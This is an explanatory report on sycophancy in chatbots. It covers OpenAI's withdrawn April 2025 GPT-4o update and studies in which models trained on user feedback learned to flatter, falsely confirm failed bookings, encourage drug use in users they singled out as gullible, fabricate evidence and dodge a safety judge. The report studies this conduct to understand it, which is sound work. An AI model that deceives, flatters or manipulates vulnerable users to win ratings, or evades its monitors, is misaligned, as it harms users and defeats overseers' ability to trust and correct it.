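These measures do not help adults who mistake a character for a person. *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* mentions a Reuters report about a retiree who talked with a flirtatious Meta chatbot. It convinced him that it was a real person and invited him to an address in New York. He fell on the way there and later died of his injuries.

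## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta's researchers judged thumbs-up ratings too easy to exploit as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. In spring 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on such ratings when it trained an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. The update flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, and reporters later added details from employees.

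### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon posted examples of extravagant praise from the model. Fortune reported that when one person wrote that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful". Another user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it "has potential". The café exchange is described in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

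OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which could endanger people's mental health.

OpenAI monitored how people used the new version and what they said about it over the weekend. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, because this could reduce the flattery without retraining. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours.

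### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI gave its first explanation that week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second post, on 2 May, was more specific. OpenAI usually tests many small changes to its training separately and then combines them in one model. This update combined better use of user feedback, changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users, and fresher data, among other things. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

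OpenAI said it had added this reward, but was less certain about the effect. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the changes might have helped make the model more sycophantic when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

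OpenAI did not report in either post what the primary reward signal measured, how much weight each signal had, or how the same model would have behaved if trained without the thumbs reward. Without that comparison, outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are firmer, writing that OpenAI's teams examined the update's components and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Their account agrees with OpenAI's but also includes no measurements.

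### How reweighting can favour flattery

An invented example shows how changes that look safe separately can become harmful together. Suppose that a reward has only two parts, one for following written guidelines and one for predicted thumbs ratings. A candid answer scores 0.8 on guidelines and 0.5 on thumbs. A flattering answer scores 0.5 on guidelines and 0.9 on thumbs. If thumbs carry a share w of the total weight, the rewards are

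candid answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

These are equal when 0.7w = 0.3, so the flattering answer wins once thumbs carry more than 3/7 of the weight, or about 43%.

Suppose the developer starts with a weight of 1.0 on guidelines and 0.3 on thumbs. One team proposes doubling the weight on thumbs. Another proposes lowering the weight on guidelines to 0.7, because the model refuses too many harmless requests. The last column of the table uses the first section's formula for the ideal result of training, with β = 0.1. It assumes that the model gave the two answers equally often before training and that the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

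| Change | Weights (guidelines, thumbs) | Thumbs' share | Reward, candid | Reward, flattering | How often the model flatters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0, 0.3 | 23% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20% |
| Lower weight on guidelines | 0.7, 0.3 | 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 | 29% |
| Higher weight on thumbs | 1.0, 0.6 | 37.5% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 41% |
| Both | 0.7, 0.6 | 46% | 0.66 | 0.68 | 56% |

The flattering answer overtakes the candid one only when both changes are made. Flattery still becomes more common with each change, so a developer who measured it while testing the changes separately would have some warning. With a much weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model (β = 0.01), that warning nearly disappears, because the model would flatter about 2% of the time after the change to thumbs alone and 91% after both changes.

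This fits OpenAI's description but does not confirm it. OpenAI did not explain how memory and fresher data, which are not reward weights, could have weakened the primary signal. A model with access to a user's opinions and past conversations may have more to agree with, so the same preference for agreeable answers could affect its responses more often.

### The decision to launch

A developer can catch the effects of a faulty reward before a model reaches the public. OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and separate safety tests. Experienced staff then talked with the model in sessions they called "vibe checks", and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test.

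The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec already discouraged it and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so a model that praised an ordinary person's bad idea would pass them.

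OpenAI released the update because user metrics were favourable, despite a few people's unease. It later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version known internally as HH performed best. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees. By then, OpenAI considered the share of people returning each day or week an important measure of success. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues had found it controversial when the company began tracking such figures in early 2023, because they cared more about impressive research than about how many people used it.

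Before the release, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and found it too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI nevertheless gave more weight to the performance metrics.

This account partly conflicts with OpenAI's. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But if the employees are right, the tone team had already identified the fault that users complained about days later.

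User approval had influenced HH twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to choose it over the other candidates. The A/B test was therefore a poor check on the reward. If training had taught the model to please users at the expense of honesty, the test would have counted this as an improvement, because it measured whether users were pleased. An A/B test can show that a reward model has overrated a model, as Meta's did with V12, but it is much less likely to reveal that a model pleases users in the wrong way.

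It is less clear why the public reaction differed so much from the test. People may enjoy praise in a single answer but find it tiresome or unsettling after a weekend of use. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical, so most people may still have liked HH. Even then, the release would not have been a success, since flattery is dangerous partly because people enjoy it.

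### Sycophancy before and after HH

OpenAI described the restored version, a March update known as GG, as more balanced. But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Altman had already received warning signs in March, when people emailed him about incredible conversations with ChatGPT, which they said understood them as no person ever had. A reward introduced in April cannot have caused sycophancy that existed in March. But OpenAI had used other user signals before then. In its first post, it describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, and in the second it calls the April reward "additional".

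The Wall Street Journal later described an older and larger source of user feedback. According to the newspaper, as quoted in the blog post *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT prompted them to make millions of times a day. Employees called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily on user signals hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they did well with users. Engineers therefore kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

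If this account is right, the April thumbs reward intensified an existing practice, which would also explain why returning to GG reduced the flattery without ending it. The account relies on unnamed people involved in the training, and asking users which answer they preferred was never meant to improve results on scientific tests. It still shows that user preference and measured ability do not always improve together in a real product.

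Harm to users is harder to connect to a particular version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and took his own life in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

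HH was available for less than a week, so it can hardly account for most of these cases. GG remained in use for much longer. But these cases alone cannot show how often ChatGPT contributed to a crisis, or whether a less agreeable model would have prevented one. OpenAI could not have answered these questions at the time either, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and had not begun searching conversations for signs of distress.

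### Promised changes and GPT-5

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a launch, if necessary on the basis of testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

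OpenAI's promise to let qualitative concerns override an A/B test addresses the April decision most directly. Its other promises are less certain to help. In its first post, OpenAI planned to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily, which would penalise praise that people soon tire of, but someone who grows dependent on a chatbot may remain satisfied with it for months. People who volunteer to test early versions may also have different tastes from other users.

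GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* claimed significant progress in minimising sycophancy. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and training data, had its own evaluators compare the two models. They found at least some problem with sycophancy 9% of the time with GPT-4o and 2% of the time with GPT-5. They also sometimes found GPT-4o more emotionally intelligent, because GPT-5's polite, professional tone could seem detached. OpenAI then used clinicians' judgements for an October update aimed at making replies to people in distress safer.

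OpenAI still used user signals in GPT-5. The product included a router, which decides which model answers each message, and OpenAI trained it continuously on when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. This creates less opportunity to reinforce flattery than rewarding every answer would, because the router chooses between models and does not change how any of them writes.

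Many users were unhappy when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed the old model from each account as soon as that account received GPT-5 (Willison, 2025). Some users said that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. After protests, Altman wrote on Reddit that "we hear you all on 4o", and OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers.

### The "code red" and user signals

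In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling OpenAI's employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told major investors that engagement had cooled and connected this to product decisions that reduced risky or harmful outputs, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman*.

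On Monday 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo calling for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Google had just released a stronger version of its Gemini assistant. *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* (Jacobs, 2025) lists the memo's aims as more personalisation, better speed and reliability, and a wider range of questions the chatbot could answer. To free up staff, Altman delayed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Castanet's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI was not making a profit and that most people used the free version of ChatGPT.

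The memo also told employees to improve the chatbot by making "better use of user signals", according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. The reporters explain that these signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to professionals' evaluations of the answers, and that an earlier shift towards such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They write that Altman believed OpenAI had mitigated the worst effects and could now benefit from the approach. One person who had worked on the model said the earlier shift had produced a "wow" increase in daily users on the company's internal dashboards.

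Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* repeats the instruction but takes it from the Journal, so it is not independent confirmation. It also quotes Altman's wish for OpenAI to top rankings such as LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. LM Arena ranks models by users' choices between two answers, which LUPO also relied on.

"Better use" could mean putting more weight on predicted ratings, correcting the ratings for known biases, or using them only to find topics where the model does badly. The memo therefore shows that Altman wanted user signals to matter more, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI repeated the training method of April 2025.

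In February 2026, Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* (2026). OpenAI had released several new models by then, so this growth cannot be credited to user signals. In March, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to give fewer unnecessary caveats and to improve its tone, relevance and conversational flow. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the update as directly reflecting user feedback in these areas.

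### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when about 0.1% of users were still choosing it every day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts this at roughly 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The percentage understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had offered it only to paying customers since August 2025.

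The remaining users were unusually attached to GPT-4o. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Some tried to build their own version through OpenAI's API, which still offered the model to developers. They objected to the newer GPT-5.2 partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. OpenAI did take the preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users choose a friendlier style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

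Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a friendly chatbot could help socially isolated people practise their social skills or keep track of their thoughts. She also expected some users to grieve for the model as they would for a friend. Users may be loyal to a model whether it helps them or makes them dependent, and a count of daily users doesn't distinguish the two. Letting people choose a warm tone may satisfy some of them at less risk, provided the model still disagrees with them when using that tone.

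### Sycophancy in the system cards of 2026

Developers now report on sycophancy and related behaviour in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic tests its models with Petri 2.0, an open-source tool that audits a model's behaviour and scores each fault from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The score combines how often a fault occurs with how serious it is, so a score of 2 does not mean the model is sycophantic in 20% of conversations.

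On this scale, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, scored about the same for sycophancy as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It did noticeably better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, according to the press report *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). But Anthropic's expert testers found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", the weakness Sharma and colleagues saw in assistants in 2023.

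In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer that measures only agreement could mistake such responses for honesty, so it helps to track them as well as sycophancy. Sonnet 5 also mentions much more often than earlier models that it may be undergoing a test, so it is less certain that its test results reflect its behaviour with ordinary users.

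The clearest evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) concerns emotional reliance, which is related to sycophancy but distinct from it, because a chatbot can encourage someone to depend on it without agreeing with a false belief. OpenAI says its models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. It trained Astra not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships, and reports that Astra handled emotional reliance better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests of conversations with under-18s. OpenAI chose unusually difficult cases for these tests and ran them with its protections for teenagers switched on, so the results do not show how often adults or teenagers become reliant on ChatGPT in everyday use.

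## Experiments with simulated users: manipulation and deception

Outsiders cannot retrain GPT-4o without its thumbs reward, but they can train an open model on a similar reward, with another language model playing the users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this about six months before the GPT-4o update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Their chat model learned to encourage drug use and theft, and to tell users that failed bookings had gone through.

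### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with simulated users. Another language model, usually a second copy of Llama, rated the replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers gave the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down, trained the chat model on those, and used the new version in the next round. This imitates a company that repeatedly releases a model, collects ratings and retrains it.

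Because thumbs do not come in pairs, the team used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed for single labels. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO first measures how far training has moved the model towards an answer:

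r = log(probability under the current model / probability under the reference model)

It then gives each labelled answer a value:

thumbs-up: λ_up × sigmoid(β(r − z))

thumbs-down: λ_down × sigmoid(β(z − r))

Training raises the average value, which makes liked answers more probable and disliked ones less so. The reference point z is the KL divergence between the two models, which is the average of r over the current model's own answers. An answer therefore counts as a gain only if the model has raised its probability more than it typically does for its own answers. The two λ weights let a developer give thumbs-down more weight than thumbs-up, or the reverse. Because the sigmoid flattens at both ends, answers that the model already strongly favours or avoids have little effect on training.

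Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO, which needs paired responses, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The choice of method probably matters little here. Williams and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they fine-tuned the model on the best-rated conversations, though the model learned more slowly and less reliably.

### What the model learned in four settings

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for the experiments, and none was repeated within a training run. In the first experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded harmful answers. Such answers appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued.

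In the therapy setting, users described an urge to drink, gamble, steal or hurt someone and wanted approval, which the trained model gave. One user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of taking medicines from her pharmacy and selling them to buy more cards. The model called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory closely so that nobody would notice.

In the booking setting, users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event ticket. The model could call a booking tool, but the tool always returned an error, which the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often said that the booking had succeeded. At other times it asked for more details as though it had not yet tried to book, or questioned whether the user really wanted to go.

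Users in the action-advice setting were only curious about something risky, such as smoking or skipping their medication. The simulation also determined whether the user went ahead, and those who did had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. In the political setting, the model already tended to agree with users, and training extended this tendency to the most extreme opinions.

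Some of these behaviours carried over to other settings. A model trained only on action advice also lied about bookings, although nobody had rewarded it for that.

### Targeting a small minority

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction probably don't want it to recommend a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. "Gameable" users rated validation highly, while the others preferred compassionate answers that set limits. Each conversation began with notes about the user, written as if from the chatbot's memory. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

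Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give those users harmful answers almost as often as when gameable users were much more common. With the other 98%, it behaved much as it had before training.

In one example of this, a model trained with 10% gameable users talked to Pedro, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job because he could barely stay awake. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take a small hit. When they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, the model praised his three days off the drug and offered to help him get through the week without it.

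Training favours a model that tells users apart. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and candid advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and candid advice 8. A model then gets the highest ratings by encouraging the susceptible users and giving everyone else candid advice.

| Policy | Susceptible users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid advice for everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
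| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average by only 0.1, which a company might not notice among its other figures. But in the first section's formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning, the probability of an answer depends on the scores of the possible answers to that prompt, not on how common the prompt is. When the notes reveal a susceptible user, encouragement scores 5 points more than candour. With β = 1 and two answers that were equally likely before training, the model would encourage such users 99.3% of the time, whether they made up 2% of the population or half of it.

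In practice, the model also needs enough examples to learn from. The team's forum post, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, argues that the number of such examples matters more than their share. If 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 had been susceptible, that would have been 10 million people.

Paid annotators offer less opportunity for this because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer and can exploit only weaknesses that annotators have in common. A product that remembers its users gives the model information about the people who rate its answers.

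### How clearly a user must stand out

Notes that describe someone as gullible make targeting easy, and a real chatbot would seldom have them. Williams and colleagues responded with further experiments, in which half of the users were gameable:

- When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, the model learned to target those who liked red. It did so faster than with the original notes, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.
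- Without notes, the model used hints in the user's message. When the hints were faint, it struggled to tell users apart in a single exchange but managed with two.
- When both groups began with identical messages, the model had to learn from the user's replies. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

These results show that the cue need not mention vulnerability. They are weaker evidence that a model could find a 2% minority from subtle hints, because mistakes lower the average rating more when susceptible users are rare. With the ratings in the table above, encouragement gains 5 points with a susceptible user and loses 6 with anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only if the probability that the user is susceptible is above 6/11, or about 55%. If half of all users are susceptible, a hint that is 1.2 times as common among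 them is enough. If only 2% are, the hint must be about 59 times as common. A long chat history might provide evidence that strong, but a single ambiguous message usually wouldn't.

The targeting result also comes only from the therapy setting. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a follow-up that reuses the simulations, notes that nothing in the action-advice and political settings clearly marked a user as gameable. The follow-up scored the original messages for how much they sought validation or how ideologically entrenched they sounded, and found too little variation for a useful comparison.

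### Safety data and a model judge

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. They first mixed safety examples into every round of training, using either Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data or PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar public dataset. This slightly reduced harm in some settings but was not very effective, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. The 2026 follow-up reports that safety training can make harmful behaviour more or less common, depending on how the environment is designed.

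The team's other remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini as a judge that vetoed harmful conversations before training, regardless of the user's rating. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, and a harm score from 1 to 5 with a veto above 2. They also tried using vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples. The judge often reduced harm, most clearly in the therapy setting, but no version worked best everywhere and none solved the problem.

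In the therapy and political settings, the judge detected most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still learned to produce them from the milder ones that remained. Among the answers the judge does not veto, one that sympathises a little with the wish to drink may still get a higher rating than a neutral one. Training reinforces this difference, and the model can then produce answers much more extreme than any it was trained on. By the end of training in the therapy setting, the judge was vetoing almost every conversation, so it could have protected users by blocking answers before they were sent.

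In the booking and action-advice settings, the judge overlooked subtler forms of influence. The researchers had told the judge that the user could not see the tool's error and that hiding the error was deceptive. False confirmations disappeared, but the model then tried to talk users out of booking. It warned someone who wanted tickets for an international film festival that reading subtitles could be tiring, and suggested starting with a shorter film. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll (2024) compared this to a dangerous game of whack-a-mole. As long as users' ratings reward manipulation, removing one form of it encourages another that is harder to detect.

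### Why standard tests missed the change

The team also checked whether an outside evaluator would have noticed a problem. It ran two of the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues, which use quiz questions and comments on users' work, and a test for toxic language in sentences the model completes. Scores rose a little in the therapy and political settings when all users were gameable. When only 2% were gameable, scores did not differ from the original model's.

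This is what one would expect of a targeted behaviour. The test questions contained no notes about a dependent user, so the model answered them as it answered most users. The tests also measured different harms. A friendly message in favour of gambling need not contain toxic language, and a false booking confirmation does not repeat a user's mistaken belief. The model trained on action advice even became less sycophantic on these tests while its advice grew worse. In the therapy setting, mixing in safety data improved the scores considerably but did not remove the harmful answers, so a developer relying on the scores would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

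One reader of the forum post suggested including information about susceptible users in the tests. A member of the team replied that this would probably catch some but not all of the harmful behaviour. It would also require the tester to know or guess which kinds of users the model had learned to single out.

The model's written reasoning was not a reliable sign of harmful behaviour either. Williams and colleagues asked the model to plan its answers in a private scratchpad, which they had not done in training. The scratchpad occasionally contained open plans to exploit a user's weakness, but far more often it contained arguments that the harmful advice was good for the user. When told that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully after taking methamphetamine, the model still recommended the drug and reasoned that the doctors were wrong. The researchers call this "RL-induced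 motivated reasoning", but caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

### The problem of scripted feedback

In the therapy setting, the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward validation, so the model unsurprisingly learned to validate them. Safety training did not prevent this, and a small minority of such users was enough to cause it. The experiment does not show that real people give such ratings.

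Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky actions that always turn out well. They reply that their aim was to show that manipulation can emerge, not to measure how often it does, and that their result holds if even a small fraction of users give feedback of this kind. The booking result also doesn't depend on users being gullible, since nobody can see a hidden error. But real customers who arrive at a hotel without a reservation will complain, and a company that waited for those complaints before training would have a better signal.

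The researchers did not test real users because repeated training and deployment would have been expensive and ethically questionable. Instead, they cited a study by Wen and colleagues, in which trained models misled people, as evidence that the effect extends to humans. That evidence is weaker now that Chandna and colleagues have found serious faults in the study's story experiments.

Other simulations answer part of the objection, because their audiences had no instruction to reward dishonesty.

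### Moloch's Bargain: competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to win over customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people with different personalities, each of whom read two competing messages, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

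El and Zou's simpler training method fine-tuned each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. Their other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Harmful content, before → after |
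|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%; populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%; populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; encouraging harm 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; encouraging harm 1.0% → 1.4% |

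Some of the changes were small inventions. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone, and a post about a bombing changed the reported death toll from 78 to 80.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look sharper than the full results do. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, but omits that disinformation fell for Llama on the same task. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The test used 1,024 products, so Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6% is about three more misleading pitches, which could easily be chance. Qwen's increase on social media is much too large to be explained that way.

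El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This closely matches the simulated customers' preferences, so the simulation predicted human taste well for this task. The comparison did not test whether any false claims in the pitches caused the preference.

### A simulated jury

Fabrication is easier to measure in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026), which used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small Qwen3 model acted as the prosecutor and a larger one as a juror, who stated the probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so any other evidence it cited was fabricated. Its reward was the change in the juror's stated probability, plus a small bonus for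 correct formatting.

With a sceptical juror, who started at 10%, training increased the 4-billion-parameter model's average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points. Fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on. The 4-billion-parameter model used false information more often with the sceptical juror, in nearly every trial, than with a neutral one, in 73% of trials.

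Wei and colleagues then examined 8,800 conversations to see which tactics went with larger shifts in belief. Misrepresentation, pressure to change one's mind and false information were among the strongest, but so were honest tactics such as logical argument. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest, so training could favour whichever tactics the model found most easily.

Not all of the fabrication was deliberate. When the researchers asked the models whether an invented claim was in the evidence, later versions were worse at recognising that it was not, even though the inventions had become more obvious. Training a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples to imitate, and a penalty for dishonest tactics. This is more encouraging than the veto experiments, but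 the penalty was easier to apply here because a judge can check a claim against a fixed list of evidence, which is not possible for advice about a stranger's life.

### Small models and real products

All these experiments trained models much smaller than those behind leading products. Williams and colleagues repeated theirs with Google's Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased in each. They expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. A more capable model can also earn its reward honestly when the task allows it, as Llama 3.1 did when Chandna and colleagues gave it the full stories. In the therapy setting, the susceptible users gave candid advice low ratings, so even a more capable model would have to give up reward to be honest with them.

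The experiments provide little evidence about manipulation that builds up over weeks. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm was not significantly higher than with one or two turns.

As evidence from real products, the researchers noted that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. In one case, a man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot on Chai's app. The chatbot's replies published in the press resembled those in the experiments, and the researchers thought Chai's engagement training could have contributed. But a handful of cases cannot establish that such training contributed, especially as companion apps may attract more vulnerable users however their chatbots are trained. The GPT-4o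 update also did not show that the model had singled out the users most likely to reward flattery.

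## What real users reward: votes, thumbs and controlled trials

Chatbot Arena is the largest public record of real people's preferences. Visitors type a prompt and vote for one of two answers. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, so a famous brand gives no advantage. Developers advertise their high rankings on the site, so they have a reason to please its voters even if they never train on the votes.

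### How votes become a ranking

The site uses the Bradley-Terry model, as reward models do, but gives each language model one score, β, instead of scoring every answer. The operators fit the scores to all the votes at once, so a model gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one. The scores measure how often voters prefer a model but don't capture their reasons.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group behind the site tried to separate style from substance. It added four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

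P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4)

Each z compares the two answers on length, headers, bold text or lists, and each γ is the weight of that feature, estimated from the votes. LMSYS computed each z by dividing the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. Twenty extra tokens therefore make a relative difference of 33% when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 2% when they have 500 and 520. The scores β then measure each model's appeal after controlling for these style features.

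Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. An increase of one unit in the normalised length difference would raise a 50% chance of winning to 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long.

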